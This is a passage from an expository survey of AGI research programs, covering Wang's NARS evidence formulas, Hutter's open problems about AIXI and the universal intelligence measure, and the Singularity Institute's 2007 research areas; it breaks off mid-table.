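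Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had already argued that people make decisions with limited information and time, which he called bounded rationality. Wang drew heavily on this idea, but he noticed that a system can satisfy it trivially by accepting only tasks it can handle. A chess program with one minute per move has limited time, but it never has to deal with a question about cooking. Wang's requirement of openness rules this out, because an open system can't limit itself to tasks it can already handle.

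Together with the word "adapt", the requirements raise the more philosophical question of what makes one answer better than another if the system can never be sure that an answer is right. David Hume raised much the same question in 1748, when he argued that no amount of past experience proves anything about the future. For Wang, the better answer is the one that the system's experience supports more strongly. If the world then changes and the answer turns out to be wrong, the system has still adapted, because Wang counts the attempt to learn from experience as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds.

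A spam filter meets only part of Wang's definition of intelligence. It has finite memory, handles messages as they arrive, and may learn from the user's corrections, but it fails the openness requirement because it can only do one kind of task. A program that sorts lists has no intelligence by this standard, however fast it is, because its ability never changes. Wang adds that such fixed abilities are often preferable. They are simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and learning doesn't help where everything changes unpredictably. Intelligence is useful where things change, but not too quickly.

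### How NARS counts evidence

NARS is Wang's attempt to build a system that meets the definition. It is a reasoning program, but it does not start from axioms, statements that it must always accept as true. It has a set of small inference rules, and it combines them as it goes, choosing steps according to what seems important and what it remembers at that moment. Any of its beliefs can change. It therefore needs to record how well its experience supports each one, and it does this with two numbers. The first is the frequency:

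frequency = positive evidence ÷ total evidence

The second is the confidence, where *k* is a positive constant that the designer chooses:

confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + *k*)

For example, a system with *k* set to 1 might be learning whether the dogs in a park are friendly. If nine of the ten dogs it meets are friendly, the frequency is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90, and the confidence is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

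Confidence measures how stable the frequency is, not the probability that the belief is true. If the eleventh dog is friendly, the frequency will become 10/11, and if it isn't, 9/11. The difference, 1/11, is 1 minus the confidence. The more dogs the system has met, the less one more can change the frequency.

Now suppose it meets ten more dogs, and only three are friendly. Its combined evidence is 12 friendly dogs out of 20, so the frequency falls to 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60, while the confidence rises to 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95. The table compares this with other cases.

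| Friendly dogs / dogs met | Frequency | Confidence (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 12 / 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 90 / 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The system has finite memory, but it doesn't have to remember every dog to do this. With *k* = 1, it can recover the total evidence from the confidence, as confidence ÷ (1 − confidence). For the first ten dogs, this is (10/11) ÷ (1/11) = 10. It can then add the next batch, as long as no dog is in both batches. The confidence also never reaches 1, however many dogs the system meets, which suits a system that must be open to new evidence.

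Wang contrasts these two numbers with probability, which gives a statement only one. The comparison is a little unfair, because a statistician who does not know what share of the dogs is friendly can use a probability distribution over the possible shares. This distribution narrows as evidence grows, so it can tell 9 out of 10 from 90 out of 100, just as NARS can. Wang's more important objection is that the rules of probability require beliefs to be consistent with one another. A system cannot guarantee this if it constantly receives new information and cannot check each item against everything it believes.

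The formulas leave some choices to the designer, including the value of *k*. With *k* = 10 instead of 1, the confidence after the first ten dogs would be only 0.50, and observing more dogs cannot show which value is right. The pooled frequency of 0.60 describes neither group, since 90% of the earlier dogs were friendly and 30% of the later ones. If different people have started using the park, 0.30 is probably the better guide. To account for such a change, a system needs a way to give old evidence less weight, in addition to the two formulas.

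Wang believes that much of what psychologists study separately comes from the same process. NARS divides its limited time among its tasks by priority, and he says this produces attention, forgetting and association without anyone programming each one separately. If he is right, a designer does not need a separate answer to each item on a list like Goertzel's.

### The objections of 2007

In 2007, in the opening chapter of the proceedings of the AGI workshop, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight doubts about their research. In his online introduction, Wang summarises them as follows:

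- Nobody can build AGI.
- General intelligence does not exist.
- Special-purpose systems do better than general-purpose ones.
- Current AI already includes AGI.
- The time for AGI research has not come yet.
- The whole subject is hype.
- The research produces nothing useful.
- AGI would be dangerous.

The doubts about general intelligence, special-purpose systems and current AI are especially relevant to Wang's method, because if any of them is correct, AGI researchers might have no questions of their own.

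The claim that general intelligence does not exist can refer to a long dispute in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists explain this by a single general ability, the *g* factor. Others doubt that it exists. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in AGI Research*, write that Wang and Goertzel quickly dismissed any connection between the *g* factor and their own concept. Wang and Goertzel used "AGI" to mean a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

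Separating the two ideas makes sense. The *g* factor is about differences between people, and a machine could be good at many things whatever explains those differences. But Serpico and Frixione argue that AGI researchers should still care about the dispute, because many AGI projects take inspiration from data on human intelligence. Wang himself now writes that the psychologists' notion inspired the concept of AGI. The phrase "given proper experience" is also a problem, because whenever a system fails to learn something, its designer can say that its experience was not the proper kind. To make the claim testable, someone would have to say in advance what experience the system will get.

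Wang largely accepted that special-purpose systems do better. In his 2006 position paper he had compared general intelligence to a pair of hands. For any given job, an engineer can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but nobody could replace their hands with a bundle of tools. Hands can pick up whichever tool suits the job, and they can manage when there isn't one. This is a good reply, but a general system will still usually look worse on any task that is already well understood. Wang himself concluded that a fair comparison would have to use tasks that neither system's designers had seen. He proposed judging a system by how widely and how quickly its abilities can change, an idea close to the one François Chollet later used for his ARC tests.

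Wang and Goertzel replied to the claim that AI already included AGI by arguing that the problems of general-purpose AI are neither a subset nor a superset of those mainstream researchers study. There was some evidence for this at the time. Wang cites a history of Strategic Computing, DARPA's programme to build machine intelligence in the 1980s and early 1990s. According to that history, connecting the components was even more crucial than developing them. This fits Brachman's worry that the field was divided by component.

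The reply looks weaker now that Wang includes ChatGPT, which came out of mainstream machine learning, in his list of representative AGI projects. His objection to equating AGI with language models is reasonable, since most of the other projects on his list work very differently. But because he requires every project on the list to be clearly oriented towards AGI, he can no longer draw the line between the two fields where he and Goertzel drew it in 2007.

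### Is the definition too vague?

Wang notes that definitions like his are often criticised as vague, because nobody has fully formalised them, and as unintuitive, because a system could satisfy them without behaving like a human or having human abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, wrote their measure of intelligence as a formula.

Wang admires the exactness of their measure but replies that a definition of intelligence can never be completely formal, because it has to describe something in the world. Mathematicians have fully specified probability with a few axioms, but people still argue about what a 70% chance of rain means. A formula for intelligence would also need interpretation.

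This answers the demand for a formula, but a definition in words can still be too loose. Wang wrote that if intelligence comes in degrees, a definition should help people determine the degree. In 2006 he wanted to measure the scope and speed of adaptation, which presumably means watching a system get better at things. In 2019 he wrote that adaptation is the attempt, not the result. By that account, a system that keeps adjusting its beliefs but never improves at anything is adapting, and it's unclear how intelligent it would be.

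Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin make a related point in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the 2019 article. They accept that the definition captures many key components of intelligence but suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in it. This change would bring the definition closer to how people describe clever animals and human experts, and would bring Wang's approach closer to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from rewards.

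A more basic complaint is that definitions do not advance research. Scientists often get a good definition only once their field is mature, and many AI researchers would rather get on with whatever produces results. Wang agrees with some of this and doesn't want research to wait for a definition. But he argues that everyone who claims to be doing AI already has a working definition, even if unwritten, which their choice of goals and tests reveals. Leaving it unstated can be harmful. If some of a project's design decisions depend on one idea of intelligence and others on an incompatible one, engineering can't fix the conflict.

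In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their 2012 book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang and Goertzel made the same case to AGI researchers as a group, calling on them to clarify, justify and organise the ideas behind their projects. They warned that any error in a project's theory will eventually show up in the project. The book's contributors still chose very different goals. Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato wanted to give machines the intelligence tests that psychologists wrote for people. Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck proposed working up through levels of intelligence, including those of animals such as the octopus. Hutter started from ideal rational behaviour instead.

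The editors concluded that the field still had not agreed on its objective. In the last chapter, Wang tried to help by proposing criteria for comparing theories. A theory should be correct about human intelligence, concrete about how to build a machine, and compact.

Wang's argument shows that researchers have definitions of intelligence, but not that those who write them down get better results. The obvious place to look for that evidence is NARS, which Wang used in 2019 to show that his definition can guide a design. It clearly did, since the system's treatment of evidence and the competition between its tasks both follow from the definition. Wang conceded, however, that most people will doubt definitions based on principles until a system built on one is widely recognised as intelligent.

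In the February 2026 update of his introduction, Wang still counts NARS among the active AGI projects and describes its ultimate goal as a thinking machine. He selected projects for their aim, activity and technical publications, so inclusion is a sign of persistence but little evidence of how well a project performs. By Wang's own standard, the best demonstration would be for NARS to learn, with limited time and memory, a wide range of tasks that its designers had not anticipated.

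## Marcus Hutter's 28 open problems in universal intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, left limited knowledge and resources out of his definition of intelligence, whereas Wang had included them. He described an ideal agent with unlimited computing power in a formula called AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists 28 questions that arose from asking what nobody had yet proved about AIXI. The questions are hard to understand without the formula, which combines three older ideas.

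### Building AIXI

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish, and a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the string.

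In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the same machine to make predictions. Imagine feeding it random coin flips in place of a program. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x:

M(x) = sum of 2^−(length of *p*), over all programs *p* whose output starts with x

To predict what comes next, keep the programs that have printed the past correctly and let them vote with these weights. Suppose the past is 1, 4, 9, 16 and only two programs fit it. One has 20 bits and prints the square numbers. The other has 25 bits and prints the squares up to 16, then zeros. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the prediction is 25 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. If the next number turns out to be 0, the shorter program drops out. Solomonoff proved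 that if some computable probability distribution generates the data, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. (Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, though on ordinary computers.)

AIXI adds actions. In each cycle it does something, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could find the best plan by looking ahead, using equations that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s. Hutter's agent doesn't know, so he replaced the true environment with Solomonoff's weighted collection of all programs:

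aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

Here *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current cycle, and *m* is the last cycle. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. Imagine one possible future, and find every program *q* that would produce both the real past and this future in response to the agent's actions. Add up their weights. Longer programs count for less.
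2. Multiply by the total reward the agent would collect in that future.
3. Work backwards from the last cycle. At each one, add up over everything the environment might return (Σ), then choose the action with the highest total (max).
4. Take the action that comes out best for the present cycle.

Hutter argued that any facet of intelligence can be expressed as pursuing a reward, so AIXI solves all the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones. He also noted that unlimited computing time would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules state exactly what winning means. It would not do the same for driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard to state precisely. AI as a whole had "not yet been well defined", he wrote, and he more modestly offered AIXI as a suggested definition.

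The modest remark fits the list better. Most of the 28 questions are not about faster algorithms, as they would be if only computational problems remained, and several are about what a word such as "optimal" or "natural" should mean.

### Four groups and three rankings

Hutter labelled the problems by the sections of his paper, from 4a to 7c, with no 5e.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
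| Induction (4a–4l) | 12 | Does seeing a white sock support the claim that all ravens are black? Which universal machine should we use? |
| Optimality of AIXI (5a–5j) | 9 | In what sense could any agent be the best in all environments? How does AIXI cope with complex but irrelevant input? |
| Uniqueness of AIXI (6a–6d) | 4 | Is there a rival theory? Does AIXI depend on its parameters? |
| Defining intelligence (7a–7c) | 3 | Can anyone build a practical test from the theory? |

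The first six induction problems are unusual because Hutter thought that Solomonoff's theory had already overcome most of them. One is the zero prior problem. If you start by treating every possible share of black ravens as equally likely and then see 1,000 ravens, all black, the probability that the next one is black is 1,001/1,002. But the probability that *all* ravens are black is still zero, because your prior gave each exact share zero probability. Solomonoff's prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, which evidence can raise. Hutter considered such arguments strong but not enough to convince other scientists, and he wanted an accessible article on each problem. He allowed that writing these articles might expose a catch in the theory.

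He also ranked all 28 problems by importance, time required and difficulty. The four problems discussed below have these ranks, where 1 means most important, most time-consuming or hardest.

| Problem | Importance | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth (5j) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Natural universal machines (4h) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Practical intelligence measures (7b) | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Prediction of selected bits (4g) | 16 | 24 | 11 |

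Hutter meant the rankings only as rough guidance on where to start, and they don't fully match his text. He wrote that the meaning of optimality (5a) was the most important of the optimality questions and probably the hardest, but the grain of truth problem ranks above it in both lists.

For questions that sounded vague, Hutter recommended a cycle of three steps:

1. Write a mathematical definition that resembles the intuitive idea, or improve an existing one.
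2. Use it to turn the question into a conjecture.
3. Prove the conjecture or refute it.

A researcher who completes the cycle has settled the conjecture for good, but no proof can show that the definition matched the original idea, which is a matter of judgement. Wang pointed out the same gap when he said that a formula for intelligence would still need interpretation.

### Learning part of a pattern

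The problem of selected bits concerns sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11 00, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. The other bits can be anything, even a sequence that no computer could generate. Hutter wrote that any child would notice the repetition, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would learn to predict the repeated bits. The convergence theorem does not apply, because it assumes that a computable process generates the whole sequence.

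The same difficulty arises when a program learns to label pictures from data that alternate between pictures and labels. The rule that connects a picture of a letter to its label may be fairly simple, even if no simple process describes which pictures people will supply. A good learner should be able to learn the rule without first modeling the pictures.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, found that the answer depends on whether Solomonoff's prior is normalised, which researchers had mostly treated as a technicality. The prior reserves some probability for the sequence ending, because some programs print a few bits and then stop, or run forever without printing more. After a certain history, it might give 0.3 to the next bit being 0, 0.5 to its being 1, and 0.2 to neither. Normalising divides the first two numbers by 0.8, giving 0.375 and 0.625.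 The normalised version learns any computable pattern of this kind, and its probability for the right bit approaches 1. The original version fails on some sequences with repeated bits, because the probability it reserves for an ending does not approach zero.

The informal question therefore contained two conjectures, one true and one false. The proof of the true one was not quite secure, because it relied on a theorem that four other mathematicians had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that theorem. They also noted that the old proof did not show how quickly the errors shrink.

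Bauwens and Kuznetsov worked this out by analysing a game in which two players take turns to assign probabilities. If a program of *k* bits generates an entire sequence, the errors on it add up to at most about 0.69*k* plus a constant. For a pattern within an arbitrary sequence, the total has no fixed limit and can keep growing, although very slowly, but the sum of the *squared* errors is always finite. Similarly, the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows forever, while the sum of their squares stays below 1. If the sum of the squared errors is finite, the errors must approach zero, so this argument establishes convergence without the private theorem.

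Their bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, so ten extra bits multiply it by at least a million. For rules that label inputs within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only polynomially. They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general, so a narrower question than Hutter's remains open.

### A formula for intelligence, and a test

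Hutter's questions about defining intelligence start from a measure that he developed with Shane Legg, whose 2008 thesis he recommended as a gentle introduction to the whole theory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any kind of system. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

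Υ(π) = sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and simpler environments count for more. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1.

A toy version has two environments. In Left, only the left of two buttons gives a reward. In Light, a lamp comes on above one of the buttons at random, and only that button gives a reward. Suppose Left has a complexity of 2 bits and Light has a complexity of 5, though realistic figures would be larger. The agent Stubborn always presses the left button. The agent Learner experiments until it finds out what gives a reward, and loses a tenth of the reward by doing so.

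| Agent | Reward in Left (weight 1/4) | Reward in Light (weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.250 + 0.016 = 0.266 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.225 + 0.028 = 0.253 |

Stubborn scores higher than Learner, which seems wrong, but adding an environment called Right, where only the right button gives a reward, reverses the order. Right is as simple as Left, so its weight is also 1/4. Stubborn gets no reward there and stays at 0.266, while Learner rises to 0.478. The full measure includes every computable environment, so for every environment that rewards a fixed habit there are others that penalise it. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this weighted reward.

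Nobody can calculate the full sum, since it has infinitely many terms and Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, named this as a major limitation of the measure. They suggested using the Speed Prior, which also takes account of how long programs run, as Hutter had. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that estimates the sum by sampling:

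1. Generate random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, to which they added a command for random numbers. Long programs come up less often, so nobody has to calculate the weights.
2. Treat each program as an environment, which reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100.
3. Discard programs that need more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, or that never read or write anything. About 90% of programs kept to the time limit.
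4. Let the agent interact with each remaining program, and average its rewards.

They also ran each program with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

Legg and Veness compared a random agent; an agent that looked only at each action's average reward; three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method; and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Its score rose consistently when it had more time to plan. Small changes to the language, such as the number of symbols, made little difference to the results.

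Getting the expected order is reassuring but weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment could show such a test to be correct. Hutter had suggested comparing scores with human IQ results, but Legg and Veness did not test people. In a related test by other researchers, with small, randomly structured environments, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspected that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people. But they found many of their own environments incomprehensible once the programs reached about 30 symbols. A person might do badly at these too, and it would be hard to tell whether the person or the test was at fault.

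### Which machine?

A more basic problem with the measure is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If a machine needed only 3 bits for Light, Light's weight would be 1/8. With just Left and Light, Stubborn would then score 0.313 and Learner 0.338, which reverses their order in the first table.

Mathematicians usually regard this dependence as harmless. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because a compiler of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. In sequence prediction, changing the machine adds at most a limited number of mistakes. But the constant can be enormous. Someone could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints *Hamlet*, making the play one of the simplest texts on that machine. Hutter wanted a way to identify "natural" machines that excluded such tricks. He thought a proper solution would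 answer one of the two most important criticisms of the field.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) tried to measure how natural each machine is, using an approach that Hutter had singled out as remarkable in an earlier version. Machines imitate one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely. Artificial machines should be hard to imitate and so come up rarely, which means the long-run share of time spent on each machine would measure its naturalness. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all machines. Restricting the set might remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine, but someone would then have to choose the restriction.

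Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of prior matters for AIXI. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as doing nothing.

1. Take an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does something, it gets zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter called this hell.
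2. Give this environment a prior weight of 0.5 and the usual mixture a weight of 0.005. The result is still a legitimate universal prior, which corresponds to some universal machine.
3. After renormalising, AIXI believes in the threat of hell with probability of about 0.99. Acting is worth at most 0.0099, because the agent gets nothing in 99% of cases and at most 1 otherwise.
4. If AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it does nothing.

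AIXI also never discovers its mistake. While it does nothing, the two possibilities predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. An ordinary predictor recovers from a bad prior because it receives the data whatever it believes, but an agent has to act to get the data it needs.

This also damages the measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI with a bad prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another version of the measure, and that on some versions doing nothing scores almost as high as possible. They also showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but that every other agent is Pareto optimal too. In problem 6d, which he ranked last of the 28, Hutter had expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the machine, but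 his paper with Leike describes AIXI as a relative theory.

Requiring a short compiler in each direction between the dogmatic machine and an ordinary machine may not exclude the dogmatic one. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The compiler in the other direction can also be short, because its length depends partly on how complicated the policy is, and doing nothing is a simple policy. Leike and Hutter added that this requirement just moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

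Leike and Hutter blamed the failure on a lack of exploration. An agent that cares more about early rewards starts exploiting its beliefs before it has tested them. BayesExp, a design that forces the agent to explore, does eventually approach the best possible reward on average. But it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, where rewards are terrible and no action can improve them. Leike and Hutter therefore ended by asking what a good criterion of optimality would be, which was Hutter's problem 5a.

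### Two ideal agents in one game

The grain of truth problem, which Hutter ranked first, arises when two AIXI agents interact. Each has to treat the other as part of its environment. But AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so each agent rules out the true description of its opponent from the start. Hutter called this the most important fundamental problem in game theory and thought a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award.

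Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the problem in 1993. They proved that if players in a repeated game give each other's actual strategies positive probability (a "grain of truth") and play the best response to their beliefs, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem is useful only if there is a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

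*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these is another strategy of the same kind, so the class has a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, it no longer contains the best response. This is typical, because a player who reasons about a class of opponents usually has to be more powerful than any of them.

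Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" T can itself consult the oracle. This seems to create a paradox, because a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. If it predicts 1 half the time and 0 the other half, the program also outputs each half the time, so neither prediction is wrong. Taylor and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which had made reflective decision theory part of its research program in 2007.

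With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a class that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They also showed that an ordinary program can approximate one of these oracles. The program's answers get closer to the right ones over time, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

A grain of truth did not guarantee good play when the agents also had to learn the rules. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, but could win all of them by playing the opposite of the first player's cycle. With dogmatic priors, both can continue like this forever because each expects any change to lead to hell. Leike and colleagues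 avoided this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent randomly picks an environment according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. This makes the agents explore enough to approach equilibrium.

This looked like a complete solution for several years. Then Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, pointed out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had concentrated on agents that use Thompson sampling in unknown games. Kalai and Lehrer's problem was about Bayesian players in a known game, and the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to it. The new paper supplies the missing proof and simplifies many of the old ones. Problem 5j was therefore settled sixteen years after Hutter's list.

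Researchers have since used the solution for other purposes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles, and a new variant of them, to agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship project, used them to return to the problem of selected bits. The argument compares a predictor that has access to the oracle with a rival built from the predictor's own forecasts:

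1. On every second bit, the rival predicts a repetition.
2. On all other bits, it copies whatever the predictor says.
3. Because of the oracle, the rival belongs to the class that the predictor takes into account, so the predictor can do worse than the rival only by a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rival's description.
4. The two differ only on the repeated bits, so the predictor's total loss on those bits has a limit.

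Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot provide such a limit for every pattern. The improvement requires an oracle that no computer can run exactly.

### Is an uncomputable ideal a good source of questions?

Someone who wants to build AGI may wonder why Hutter's problems matter, since nobody will ever run AIXI. Wang's approach suggests a stronger objection. If intelligence is a way of coping with insufficient resources, a theory that assumes unlimited resources leaves out what it was supposed to explain. Hutter's list gives this objection some support. It has almost nothing about what a system should forget or how it should divide its time between tasks, which are questions that follow directly from Wang's definition. Problem 7b, which asks for versions of the measure with limits on time or memory, comes closest.

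Hutter replied by comparing AIXI to minimax, a strategy for two-player games such as chess. A minimax player chooses the move that leads to the best outcome if the opponent always finds the strongest reply. John von Neumann showed that this is the right strategy in principle. Nobody can calculate it for chess, because there are too many possible games, but most chess programs have approximated it by looking some moves ahead and estimating who is winning. Hutter thought AIXI could guide AI in the same way.

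The comparison is partly right. MC-AIXI's score improved as it planned more, just as a chess program usually improves when it searches further. Some of the questions also apply to programs with limited computing power. Two ordinary programs with the same computing power can't both simulate each other completely, so they face a version of the grain of truth problem. Anyone who trains a program to label photographs wants it to learn the labels without needing a complete model of the photographs. The question of whether to normalise Solomonoff's prior, however, arises only because some programs never finish.

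Direct approximation is much harder than in chess, however. Hutter had described a cut-down version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps. Its computing time in each cycle is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, or about 10³⁰ times *t* when *l* is just 100 bits.

A second difference came to light only in 2015. The rules of chess determine minimax, so two programmers who approximate it are aiming at the same strategy. Two programmers who approximate AIXI first have to choose a universal machine, and if one of them chooses badly, a better approximation may only come closer to an agent that does nothing. Hutter had ranked the choice of machine as the hardest problem on his list. Of these four problems, it is the one on which researchers got stuck at the first step of his cycle, because they had no satisfactory definition of "natural".

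## The Singularity Institute's research program of 2007

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, was more concerned with systems that would change than with ones like Hutter's ideal agent, which always follows the same formula. Its researchers expected that an AGI would eventually program well enough to rewrite its own code, and that the improved version would do the same again. They found their open questions by asking what people would have to know before they could build such a system safely.

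According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly" they meant the system would benefit people and keep doing so as it improved. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". On his website, Yudkowsky concludes that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may decide the future of all intelligence that comes from Earth.

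### What earlier AI left out

The institute had a theory of how minds work before it had a research program. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that intelligence is a "supersystem" of interdependent, specialised parts. He compared these parts to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body. Losing it stops a person from functioning altogether, rather than making them a slightly worse hunter.

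Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, as physicists look for one equation behind many phenomena. He called this "physics envy". Each project tried a single idea, such as logic or networks of artificial neurons, and researchers dropped the idea when it did not explain everything. His example was Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify themselves. Its results were striking, though possibly exaggerated, but almost nobody reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat in his next project, Cyc.

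The chapter divides a mind into five levels, each built on the one before. The butterfly examples below extend one of Yudkowsky's own.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What programmers write, or neurons in a person | Instructions that process numbers |
| Sensory modalities | Systems for sight, sound and other senses | Detecting edges, textures and movement |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Butterfly" |
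| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "There's a blue butterfly on the window" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that solve a problem | Working out how to let it outside unharmed |

In Yudkowsky's view, the most damaging mistake in AI was to build a high level without the levels below it. He imagined researchers who want a computer to add two 32-bit numbers but have never heard of binary addition. They write down separate facts, such as 21 + 16 = 37, and would need 18 billion billion of them to cover every pair of numbers. They might launch projects to collect the rest over the internet, or debate how the symbol "thirty-seven" gets its meaning. A few rules would produce every answer if the program represented each number as a row of bits.

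Yudkowsky thought that many problems with common sense had the same cause. If Anna walks from A to B and then from B to C, she has been to all the places along the way. A program that stores knowledge only as statements needs a rule for this and for countless similar facts, while a program that can form an image of the route can get them from the image. He admitted his analogy was partly unfair, since it did not prove that the missing levels caused AI's real difficulties.

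The second mistake was to hand-code what a system should learn for itself. Evolution gave people the machinery to see butterflies but no knowledge of them. Yudkowsky warned that an AI given such knowledge might be unable to modify it, and would miss the related things it would have learned by acquiring the knowledge itself. This puts him closer to Voss than to Goertzel in their disagreement about loading databases. He did allow programmers to supply some concepts at first, provided that the system soon replaced them with its own.

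The chapter reports no working system, and much of its evidence comes from human brains, although there may be other ways to build a mind. Yudkowsky later wrote that he no longer considered the theory useful for building AI from scratch, but that it was still a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He also called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. A designer who knows the levels of a mind still cannot tell from them whether a system that can rewrite its lowest level will keep its goals.

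### Eight research areas

Goertzel became the institute's director of research in 2007. The institute then planned a first phase of theory and tools, and a second focused on designing and building an AGI. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a blogger's April 2011 copy of its undated program page, lists eight areas.

| Area | Examples of the planned work |
|---|---|
| 1. Mathematical theory of general intelligence | Define intelligence and Friendliness exactly; study systems that rewrite themselves |
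| 2. Interdisciplinary theory of AGI | Agree on a shared vocabulary; study how to teach a "baby" AGI |
| 3. Ethical issues | Work out what a beneficial outcome is and how AIs would behave towards one another |
| 4. Existing open-source projects | Improve the virtual world AGISim and adapt Lojban, a constructed language based on logic |
| 5. Safe software infrastructure | Create efficient programming languages whose programs people can prove correct |
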